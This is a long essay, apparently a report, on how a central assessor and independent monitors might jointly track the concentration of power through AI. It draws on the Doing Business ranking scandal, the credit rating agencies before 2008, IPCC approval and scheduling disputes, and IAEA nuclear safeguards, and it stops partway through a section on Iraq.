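# Combining one authoritative assessor with many independent monitors to track AI power

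## Why combine one central monitor with many independent ones

AI power concentration is the gathering of economic, political or military power by a few people or organisations through control of advanced artificial intelligence. They might be a company, a government, or a small group inside either. A response would require someone to establish from evidence that this was happening, say so in public, and be believed by enough governments and citizens. Other fields, including climate science and nuclear arms control, have faced the same problem with other dangers and have mostly relied on a mixture of central bodies and independent monitors. A central body gathers the findings of others and issues one official assessment. An independent monitor collects or analyses evidence under its own control and can reach its own conclusion.

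### What a monitor would have to establish

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs borrow Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Their extreme case has three components: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A sudden lead in capability inside one laboratory could enable an actor to acquire such power. The new order might become entrenched if a head of state or a company's chief no longer needed the cooperation of generals, officials or directors because loyal AI systems carried out the orders instead.

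Some of the relevant facts are easy to count. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures bear only on the first component. A firm can dominate the supply of chips without disempowering a majority, so someone still has to judge from these figures whether there is "too much power in too few hands", and a party that dislikes the judgement can dispute it while accepting every figure. The third component adds a deadline, because a finding is of little use once the new order is entrenched. A party hoping to escape a finding can therefore delay it instead of refuting it.

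The monitored parties would have good reason to interfere with a monitor. An adverse finding could lead to a company being regulated or broken up, and a government that relies on the company's AI systems for surveillance or war may be just as unhappy with the finding. Governments also tend to appoint and fund official monitors. The danger is usually called capture, which means control or decisive influence over a monitor by those it monitors, or by those who fund, appoint or host it. A single government could fund, appoint and host an AI monitor while also being monitored by it. Stead and Hobbs also count control over facts and knowledge as a form of power, so an actor who had gained enough of it would be well placed to discredit whoever reported the gain.

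Few official bodies are currently responsible for monitoring AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and seventeen others. Eleven of the twenty have set up an AI safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body, but none of these has a duty to monitor breaches of AI prohibitions. Only six jurisdictions name a monitor independent of the regulated party, and it is always a body that already existed for another purpose, such as a court, a police force or a certification body. Most of the others name no monitor, and a few leave the regulated party to monitor itself. A shift in who holds power is also harder to monitor than banned uses and serious incidents.

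### The case for a single body, and the Doing Business affair

The main attraction of a single body is its authority, meaning how far governments and the public treat its findings as settled enough to act on. If a dozen organisations publish different estimates, a minister who does not want to act can cite the mildest. If there is one official assessment, the minister has to accept it or openly reject it. A single body can also be given better access. A statute or treaty can oblige companies to open their records to a named inspectorate, but a legislature seems unlikely to make them do so for anyone who asks.

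Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of international institutions and found that political power and efficiency both favour centralisation. Their example of political power is the World Trade Organization, whose rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. On efficiency, they point out that poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting of every forum, and that scattered institutions must all hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts. Cihon and colleagues focus more on rule-making than on monitoring, but both points seem to apply to monitoring too.

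The main worry about central institutions is that they are slow to set up and brittle once in place, because the qualities that make them powerful also make them worth capturing. Centralisation may make lobbying cheaper by offering "a single locus of influence".

For example, the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start a company, obtain credit, pay taxes and so on, and governments cared a good deal about their places. The Bank hired lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to work out how some of the rankings had changed. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

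By mid-October 2017 the team had finished that year's report, which ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before, and one of the team's leaders had sent it to the printer. The Bank was then negotiating with its member governments, including China, for more capital, and senior Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put the country 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons and asked for a simulation that counted only the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but that raised China's peers as well. Finally, a few of the report's managers looked for entries open to some "reasonable question" and changed three of them, which returned China to 78th.

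In *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva* (2021), Georgieva wrote that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" that concerned her. *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021) reported that the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, had also reviewed the matter, and that its executive board said the review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she played an improper role. Kim told the investigators that his staff may have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction. An earlier review by the Bank had confirmed that entries were altered.

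Little of this required outright corruption. Machen and colleagues explicitly decline to accuse the Chinese officials of misconduct, since governments often took a strong and legitimate interest in their rankings. China was both a country being assessed and a shareholder whose money the Bank wanted, and people inside the Bank drew their own conclusions. Two years later, on a director's instructions, the same team altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it overtook Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was then buying advisory services from the Bank, some of them on matters that the report scored. Pressure could also work against a country. The director distrusted Azerbaijan's government and had three of its reforms left out, although the team's own audit had confirmed most of the country's reforms.

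Nobody outside the Bank could see any of this. Inside, staff on short-term contracts feared for their jobs and in some cases for their right to remain in the United States, and the team did not take its concerns to the department's management until the director had left. The first internal report came in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the change to China's data. The World Bank (2021) paused the series, commissioned reviews and audits, and discontinued it in September 2021, so an attempt to please a few governments left everyone without the index. The investigators recommended that the Bank consider giving outside researchers the underlying data after each year's publication, as an independent check. That would have helped, though perhaps less than it seems, because the released data would have contained the altered entries. To catch the alteration, an outsider would have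 needed the original responses the team worked from.

### The case for many, and the rating agencies

The case for many independent monitors begins with duplication, which administrators have traditionally regarded as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau defended it in *Public Administration Review* in 1969, using the example of an airliner that landed safely with a rudder problem because the pilot used other features of the aircraft. Landau observed that commercial airliners are reliable because they are very redundant. Similarly, having two public agencies do the same job may be worth the cost, because when one fails the other is still there.

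Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, found related evidence in her studies of American police. Her husband Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues had introduced the term "polycentric" in 1961 for arrangements with many formally independent centres of decision. Reformers at the time saw this as a problem in American cities and wanted to merge the many small police forces around each city into one. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared forces serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and elsewhere, and found no case in which a large centralised department did better across their several indicators. They also found that metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments handled direct services such as patrol and only a few producers ran the radio communications and crime laboratories that all the departments used.

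It is uncertain how far this applies to monitoring AI. Ostrom was measuring the efficiency of a service to residents, who could see the results for themselves, and police are not usually paid by the people they investigate. Still, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect a loss of human control over AI systems, proposes that governments, safety institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual practitioners all contribute. One might follow chip purchases through company filings while another watches developer forums for odd behaviour by AI agents. The paper calls this openness "a structural advantage". It may be one because, as Cihon and colleagues argue, all of a decentralised system's component institutions would have to break at once for it to collapse as a central institution can.

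Many monitors can still fail at the same time. Landau's argument depends on parts failing for separate reasons, and adding parts does not ensure that. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warns that adding security forces at nuclear sites may even reduce security. The costliest example of monitors failing together is probably the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

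Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominated the grading of securities that banks built from American home loans. Investments with the top grade, AAA, had historically carried an expected loss of less than 0.05%. A Senate investigation found that the agencies later cut to junk status 93% of the AAA securities built on subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) and issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007 (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). Moody's and S&P announced their mass downgrades within days of each other in July 2007. Until then, an investor who doubted one agency's grade and checked another's would usually have been reassured.

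A common cause is one event or dependency that disables or biases several monitors together, and here there were at least two. The banks that sold the securities paid for the grades, and the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. The agencies also lacked the same information, because the riskier kinds of mortgage were too new for anyone to know how often borrowers would default. When better estimates arrived, neither of the two largest agencies used them to retest the securities it had already graded. S&P adopted a model in July 2006 that required a 40% larger cushion against losses on some subprime securities, and Moody's also strengthened its model.

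Competition pushed the credit rating agencies to loosen their standards, when it might have led them to expose one another. A bank that disliked one agency's terms could go to another, and an S&P analyst complained in an email of having to "massage" the mortgage numbers "to preserve market share". After the collapse, the head of Moody's told employees that Fitch and S&P "went nuts". In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), Raiter, who had run mortgage ratings at S&P until 2005, blamed all three firms and began his list of causes with the lack of official oversight. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an independent panel that reported in 2011, called the agencies "key enablers" of the meltdown. It found much the same pattern among regulators, since the government had let financial firms choose their own regulator, in "a race to the weakest supervisor".

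Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues wrote that whether formally independent centres really function independently is an empirical question in each case. The rating agencies had separate owners and staffs, and no superior could order them to agree, but having the same sort of customer was enough to stop them from functioning independently.

### The nested design

A nested design aims to get the benefits of both arrangements by having a central body synthesise the work of monitors that also act independently of it. The central body provides a single assessment that governments find hard to ignore. The monitors keep their own evidence and the right to speak, so anyone who pressures the central body has to deal with people outside it who know what the evidence was. This design loosely resembles Ostrom's police forces, with their many patrols and few laboratories.

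Combining a central monitor with independent ones does not automatically cancel the faults of either. Banking rules before 2008 in effect combined the two. Regulators set the capital a bank had to hold partly by the credit rating agencies' grades, and so gave official weight to an error the agencies shared. However the rules are drafted, any monitor free to contradict the central body could also give a government a convenient second opinion. Adding monitors makes them less likely to miss a real danger, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. It also makes false alarms more likely, because any one monitor can raise one. A central body that weighs the monitors' claims can reduce the confusion, but it can also use that power to bury them.

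There is some evidence on whether the combination works in practice. Climate science, nuclear safeguards, nuclear test detection, ozone protection and famine classification all have arrangements of roughly this form, and the AI assessment bodies of 2026 are beginning to acquire one. The most informative episodes are those in which a government, a funder or a monitored party tried to delay, silence or discredit a finding. The answers to four questions help predict how such an episode ends, which an organisation chart does not.

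1. Who collects the raw evidence? The *Doing Business* team held the original responses, so when its managers changed three entries no outsider could compare the before and the after.
2. Who may publish alone? A monitor that needs the central body's permission to speak adds little protection, because whoever captures the central body has silenced the monitor too. The rating agencies had this freedom in full and gained nothing by it, which is why the question cannot stand by itself.
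3. Who can block the central finding? At the World Bank an aide to the president could hold back a report that its own team had approved. Elsewhere the power may lie with a single member state, or with a committee that has to reach consensus.
4. Who pays? This covers more than the annual budget. The Bank's shareholders and its advisory clients were among the countries it ranked, and the agencies drew their fees from the sellers of the securities they graded. Several monitors with one paymaster may amount to a single monitor for the purpose that matters most, and the dependence can stay invisible until the day the paymaster objects.

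## Climate: how the IPCC turns independent research into one assessment, and what happens when governments stall it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is probably the best-known body that turns other people's research into one official assessment. People designing panels on newer dangers, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, tend to use it as their starting point. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries now belong. It does no research and collects no climate data. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to assess thousands of published papers, and the panel has completed six full assessments since 1990.

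The universities, weather services and space agencies that produce the underlying research can publish whenever they like. The panel therefore differs from the World Bank's *Doing Business* team, which held the original evidence and could alter it without being seen. Because climate papers are in libraries all over the world, a government that wanted to suppress a finding would have to target the panel's account of the research, and the panel's procedure gives it several chances to do so.

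### From outline to approved summary

Each assessment has three main volumes, each produced by a separate working group. The first covers the physical science, the second covers the impacts of climate change and how people adapt to them, and the third covers ways of cutting emissions (mitigation). A synthesis report then combines the three.

Under rules last amended more than a decade ago (IPCC, 2013), a meeting of experts drafts an outline for each volume. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree the report's scope, schedule and budget. They cannot alter findings at this stage because none have been written, but they can keep a subject out of the outline or fail to agree on a date.

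Governments nominate authors, as do the working group's officers and the panel's observer organisations, which include universities and charities. The officers, whom governments elect, then select the authors. They have to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and they may choose people nobody nominated. A government can therefore nominate only scientists whose views it likes, or nominate none, but it cannot keep a particular scientist out by itself.

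The authors draft their chapters mainly from published literature and must describe rival views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments. The authors must take account of the comments, but they decide what the chapter says.

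At the final session, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, consulting the authors to make sure that it matches the chapters. They accept the chapters as a whole, without going through the wording, and the content remains "the responsibility of the Lead Authors". The front cover must state that governments have not approved the volume in detail. Delegates can therefore soften or delete a sentence in the summary, but they would have great difficulty inserting one that the chapters contradict. The authors may later adjust a chapter to fit the summary, so a little of the delegates' wording can enter the chapters, though the authors must list any such change in writing.

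After the panel accepts a report, it publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. Anyone can then compare what the scientists proposed with what the governments approved.

The comparison does not reveal all political influence. *Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on how the panel writes its reports, finds the political struggle most visible in the final session but traces it back to the election of officers, the approval of the outline, the nomination of authors and the comments on drafts. Influence at those stages is harder to detect because a topic that never entered the outline leaves very little trace, while a sentence that delegates delete can still be found in the published drafts.

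### What approval does to the text

In 2016 Katharine Mach and three colleagues at the Carnegie Institution for Science published a systematic study in *Science Advances* of how the summaries change. They found that government review and approval usually made a summary longer, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. They followed one summary through every stage, and most of its revision took place before the final session. *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016), Carnegie's press release, describes those earlier edits as concerned with clarity and scientific rigour. Delegates' changes during the session focused more on policy relevance, further examples and nuances of expert judgement. Summaries shrank only where the subject was politically sensitive and governments failed to agree.

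Mach argued that agreeing on every sentence "builds ownership of the science" among governments as well as researchers. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reported that her co-author Christopher Field called the approval process "a little jewel". Field was defending a process he had helped to run as co-chair of the working group on impacts, but the measurements do not depend on his opinion. A more serious problem is that such measurements show how a text typically changes, while a government may care about only one or two sentences.

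In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary for the IPCC's fifth assessment. Figures in the draft showed how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. The 1992 UN climate convention puts heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries, and the figures would have drawn attention to fast-growing economies that were not on the list. Delegates could not agree on the figures, so they removed them and the accompanying text from the summary. Carbon Brief, which covers climate science and policy, reported complaints from some of the scientists and a range of views published in the journal *Science*. Navroz Dubash and two co-authors argued there that the way the IPCC authors presented the data also had political implications. This is surely right, since someone had to choose the groups.

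Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that governments had also removed almost three-quarters of the section summarizing it. They cut any passage that made even one government uncomfortable.

All the deleted material stayed public in the full report, but it lost authority because ministers and negotiators work from the summary. The cuts removed statements about which countries were emitting what and how countries might cooperate, but hardly touched the physical science. That is a discouraging precedent for a body that tracks AI power, because its main finding would have to be about particular companies and governments.

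The usual defence of letting governments approve the text is that once a delegation has agreed to a sentence, it cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the approval sessions, describes a general expectation that nobody can question an approved statement in other negotiations, particularly the UN climate talks.

This has limits. Governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, but within two months four of them had found a way to weaken the report. At the UN climate conference in Katowice that December, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would only agree to "note" it. They disputed the report's standing rather than any particular finding, which gives the defence some support.

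Critics also argue that seeking consensus leads the panel to understate danger. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". A common example is sea level. The 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but the range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists had no agreed way to model it. Six years later the next assessment included an estimate, and the top of its range for high emissions rose to nearly a metre. The 2007 summary stated the omission openly, but readers who remembered only the numbers would have taken away the lower figure. The omission came from the scientists rather than from governments, and it shows how leaving out what scientists cannot agree on may mean leaving out the worst of the danger.

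However, Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes a preprint by Galiani and colleagues which reports that IPCC summaries make more extreme claims than the chapters they summarize. Pielke calls the result preliminary because the data files were not yet available. Both criticisms could be true. Brysse and colleagues compared scientists' estimates with how the climate turned out, while Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with chapters, so the chapters could be cautious even if the summaries emphasize their most striking claims.

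### How independent the research is

The panel's findings carry weight partly because many institutions reach them separately. Projections of future warming rest heavily on climate models, which are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Dozens of these models exist, in many countries. Agreement among most of them can give false reassurance, as the credit rating agencies did to investors before 2008.

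In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler checked how well 24 leading models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century. Many of the models erred in the same places and the same direction, whereas the errors of independent models would have been largely unrelated. Pennell and Reichler calculated that the 24 models carried about as much information as eight independent ones would have (between seven and a half and nine, depending on the method). Models from the same institute were especially alike, but the resemblance extended to models from institutes with no obvious connection. Each additional model added less new information than the one before.

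In a 2013 paper on what they called climate model genealogy, Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman studied where the resemblance comes from. They compared the newest generation of models with the previous one and drew up a family tree. Most models descended closely from their own predecessors, and some included ideas or code from other institutes. They wrote that this dependence makes agreement among models harder to interpret and "largely goes unnoticed".

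Sharing code does not mean the models are wrong, and the new generation matched observations better than the old. It is also sensible for an institute to borrow good code instead of writing something worse. Eight independent models are still much better than one, but anyone who treats them as 24 will be too confident, and an error in a widely shared component could affect many models without being noticed.

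A central body that weighs its sources can correct for this, and the IPCC has done so at least once. Several of the models available for its Sixth Assessment Report warmed faster than the historical record and evidence from past climates could support. The report used observations and other evidence to narrow the range of its main temperature projections, rather than simply averaging the models. This was possible because climate researchers can test models against more than a century of measurements. Probably no one would have a comparable record for AI power.

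### Six sessions without a date

In the current cycle, governments have found a more effective way to interfere than editing, although some would deny that they are interfering.

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. Keating's *Q&A* (2026) recounts that governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the synthesis report in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three working group volumes. They tried again in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok. The Hangzhou session, in February 2025, ended more than thirty hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In Lima that October, the working groups' co-chairs offered a compromise with longer deadlines, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) found both sides as entrenched as before. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented'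 in IPCC history* (2025) described the failure as "unprecedented" in the panel's history.

The dates matter because of the global stocktake, a review of countries' progress on climate change held every five years under the Paris Agreement. It is meant to guide their next national targets. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in November 2028, so a volume published in 2029 will miss it.

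The sixth attempt took place in Addis Ababa in October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained at the end of the week. All of them put the physical science volume in April or May 2028. Two would have finished the other volumes by that September or October, in time for the conference. The third left mitigation until February 2029, and the fourth left both impacts and mitigation until 2029. The dispute was therefore over the timing of the volumes on what climate change does to people and what governments might do about it. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting on the Friday evening. It had run over time, and *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, 2026) reported that many delegations from the least developed countries and small island states had already had to leave.

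Many developed countries, along with the small island states and the least developed countries, wanted everything finished in 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those who resisted. They wanted a lighter review burden and more time for scientific rigour, filling research gaps and consultation at home. India told the Addis Ababa meeting that its concern was the "meaningful participation" of scientists in developing countries. Kenya wanted a schedule that kept those countries adequately represented. Saudi Arabia objected to a workplan that served "the political priorities of a select group".

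These are reasonable points. The panel selected its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline gives them less than three years. A small environment ministry may have to comment on several very long drafts at once while also preparing for the UN talks. Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, a group of NGO observers sympathetic to this view, but the early departures from Addis Ababa show she is right that a government with few staff is at a disadvantage when the panel hurries.

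Lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The least developed countries and small islands have some of the smallest delegations, yet they mostly want the earlier dates. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting quotes an envoy from a Pacific island state who called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying the reports. The slower camp also seems to dislike some of the content. At the Bangkok session in March 2026, Saudi Arabia, with India's support, demanded that the panel delete an annex on a workshop about tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly. They called the concept scientifically flawed and complained that the panel had never approved the topic. The annex only described the workshop, and the progress report it appeared in did not need approval. Skea refused to delete the annex and moved on.

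An outsider cannot tell how much of the delay comes from honest concern about participation and how much from a wish for a stocktake without fresh science, and a single country may have both motives. Either way, a few determined governments can in practice block a decision for as long as they like, because the panel works by consensus and members are only supposed to make every effort to reach it. They can also make the record of who blocked it unclear. At Bangkok, Germany and France complained that the minutes of past sessions did not show who had said what. Saudi Arabia objected to any count of how many speakers had supported a position, and India added that, under consensus, the number for or against did not matter. The panel put off approving three sets of minutes. Outsiders know the countries' positions only because the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, whose writers attend the closed meetings,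 publishes them by name.

The dispute over the timetable then spread to the budget. A budget has to pay for particular meetings in particular years, so some governments rejected proposals that seemed to favour the other side's dates. Saudi Arabia had predicted this in March, when Skea left the timetable off the draft agenda, and warned that postponing the issue until October might leave the panel with no budget. Separately, the trust fund that pays for the panel's work was spending more than it received and was on course to run out by 2028. Berwyn (2026), in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, reported that scientists working on the new volumes had warned about both the funding and the dates in an open letter.

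Without a budget for 2027, the panel would have had to stop much of its work at the end of December. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session quotes Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explaining that the secretariat would not have been allowed to spend even the money it had. Governments met again from 1 December. They met online, which was cheaper but made the problem of participation worse. More than thirty African countries had written beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

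Early on 4 December the governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". The panel announced in a press release that work could continue on every planned report. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) notes that Robert Vautard, one of the co-chairs for physical science, found this "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

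The governments put off the timetable once more, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had told Carbon Brief in April 2026 that the panel could publish all the volumes by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have already got it, without persuading anyone or disputing any scientific finding. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*, the UN's climate chief had reminded the Bangkok session that 194 nations recently stressed how much the stocktake needed the panel's science. Many of the governments whose deadlock is holding up that science had therefore already said the stocktake needs it.

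### Working round a blockage

The authors have kept drafting, and by autumn 2026 experts were registering to review the first drafts. Scientists have also found ways to do without some of what governments normally provide, including one that arose because the United States left.

The US State Department used to nominate American experts for IPCC reports and pay for selected authors to travel. It stopped doing both in February 2025. The US government then missed both of the panel's sessions that year, after attending every one since 1988, and in January 2026 it announced that it intended to withdraw from the panel. *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* (2026), from the American Geophysical Union (AGU), describes how American universities responded. Ten universities and colleges that were already observer organisations formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC in March 2025, and the AGU, a scientific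 society, agreed to host it. Observers may nominate authors, and the alliance nominated about 280 in April. In December it nominated another 33 for a report on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

The panel chose 664 authors for the three main volumes, 46 of them American. The fifth assessment had 210 Americans, but the US withdrawal does not account for most of the fall. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* quotes Pamela McElwee, who helped to coordinate the nominations, as saying that the total was as high as in the previous cycle. The United States still had more authors than any other country. One of them, Katherine Calvin, kept her post as co-chair of the mitigation group after the US government dismissed her as NASA's chief scientist. Private donors have paid for some authors' travel.

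All this worked because the procedures the panel adopted in 1999 let observers, as well as governments, make nominations. But the alliance cannot replace the US government in other respects. It cannot join member states in approving a summary or commit the United States to anything, and paying for authors' travel does not replace a government's contribution to the trust fund. If approval is meant to prevent governments from disowning the findings later, a government that stays away remains free to disown them, whatever its scientists have written.

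The other workaround addresses the long gaps between assessments. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, is the fourth in a series of annual updates. A team of more than seventy people, many of them IPCC authors, applied the methods of the sixth assessment to over forty datasets. They estimated that by 2025 human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C since the late nineteenth century and was adding 0.27°C a decade. They also found that the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet is gaining heat, had more than doubled since the 1976–1995 period.

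The paper appeared in a scientific journal, so no government could delay it or remove a figure. It can also be used to check what governments report about their own emissions. For 2023, national greenhouse gas inventories totalled 45.7 billion tonnes, 10.6 billion less than Forster and colleagues' main estimate. Most of the gap comes from different definitions, because the inventories give countries credit for extra carbon that their managed forests absorb. About 1.6 billion tonnes of the gap comes from the inventories' lower figures for energy, industry, farming and waste. The paper also cites several recent studies in which estimates from atmospheric measurements were higher, on average, than the national inventories.

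The updates have kept one part of the panel's work current, so negotiators at the 2028 stocktake will have recent figures for warming and emissions whatever happens in Singapore. But this part was the least disputed, since every timetable in Addis Ababa had the physical science volume ready by May 2028. Forster and colleagues do not try to match the breadth of an IPCC assessment. They say little about how people can adapt or which policies cut emissions, which are subjects of the two volumes governments have been arguing over. They also kept largely to the methods of the sixth assessment, so any mistakes in those methods would carry over. Governments did not approve the paper, so they are free to ignore it.

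The series may not be able to continue in its present form. Forster and colleagues warn that "geopolitical and public funding decisions" threaten future monitoring, and they single out the ocean and satellite measurements used to calculate the energy imbalance. Their record of atmospheric carbon dioxide comes from a laboratory of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the US government, which is leaving the panel. For methane and several other gases, they average the laboratory's readings with those of a second network, which gives some protection. The panel's assessments use the same observations, so a government that stopped paying for them would damage both the official assessment and the independent update.

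## Nuclear safeguards: how international inspectors and national intelligence check each other

Unlike the atmosphere, a uranium plant can be hidden under a mountain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, therefore collects much of its own evidence, which the IPCC never does. The independent monitors around it are mostly the intelligence services of governments that often have quarrels with the country they are watching. Diplomats call these services' satellites, sensors and listening posts "national technical means".

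Inspectors can enter a building and measure what is there, but usually only with a government's permission. Intelligence services don't need permission, but people in other countries have little reason to believe them. Each can make up for the other's weakness, as long as the inspectors stay independent of the intelligence services.

### What inspectors measure and who decides

Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and agree to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

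The work is much like an audit. A government reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, where it keeps them and when it moves them. Inspectors check the reports by counting and weighing containers, measuring the radiation they give off and sending samples to laboratories. They fit seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves the contents between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles. Enriching uranium (raising the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel both scatter such particles, which are difficult to clean up completely. If the particles do not match the work a government has declared, the agency asks the government to explain the difference.

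How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives standard intervals of a month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection, inspectors aim for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of noticing that a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, has gone missing. The agency tells its members that it cannot offer absolute assurance.

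Once a year the agency tries to draw a safeguards conclusion about each country. It draws one only if its staff have done enough checking, resolved every discrepancy and found no sign of a problem. For a country with only the basic agreement, the conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the country has also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and staff have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. A team of specialists on the country writes the evaluation, an internal committee reviews it, and the Director General reports the result to the Board of Governors.

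The Board, made up of 35 member governments, decides whether a country is in "non-compliance" with its agreement. It can decide by majority vote, so a few governments cannot hold up a finding as they can at the IPCC. The Board can then report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, although any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them.

Governments do not always vote on the technical facts alone. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and extracted plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. The quantities were very small and South Korea cooperated, but it was also an ally of several influential members, including the United States, which pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

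The agency also inspects the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers much less thoroughly than other states. They volunteer some of their plants for inspection and may later withdraw material from safeguards. The United States, Russia and China therefore face some of the lightest inspections, even though they have some of the best means of watching others. This problem would be worse with AI, because the states best able to monitor others are also leading suspects.

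### What happens to a tip from another government

Most of the agency's information comes from its own inspections and from the inspected governments, which send it around 700,000 accounting entries a year. It also reads scientific papers and trade data, and buys photographs from about twenty commercial satellite companies. A government, an organisation or an individual may also offer information about another country, which the agency calls third-party information. This may be a routine note that an exporter refused a suspicious order for equipment, or it may come from a spy. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes third-party information as a very small part of the whole, and nobody is obliged to provide it.

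When the IAEA receives a tip, specialists consider whether it makes technical sense and compare it with everything else the agency knows about the country. If it still seems worth pursuing, they first ask the country about it, and most cases end there. Otherwise the agency can ask to visit a site and take its own samples. The tip helps determine where inspectors go and what they ask, but the agency's conclusion is supposed to rest on its own findings. As of 2014, the IAEA had found some tips accurate and others not credible.

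This division of labour grew out of a failure in Iraq.

### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq's declared material was in order, and the Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes the country as having been "outwardly in full compliance". Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and checked its reactor fuel. Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the site that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

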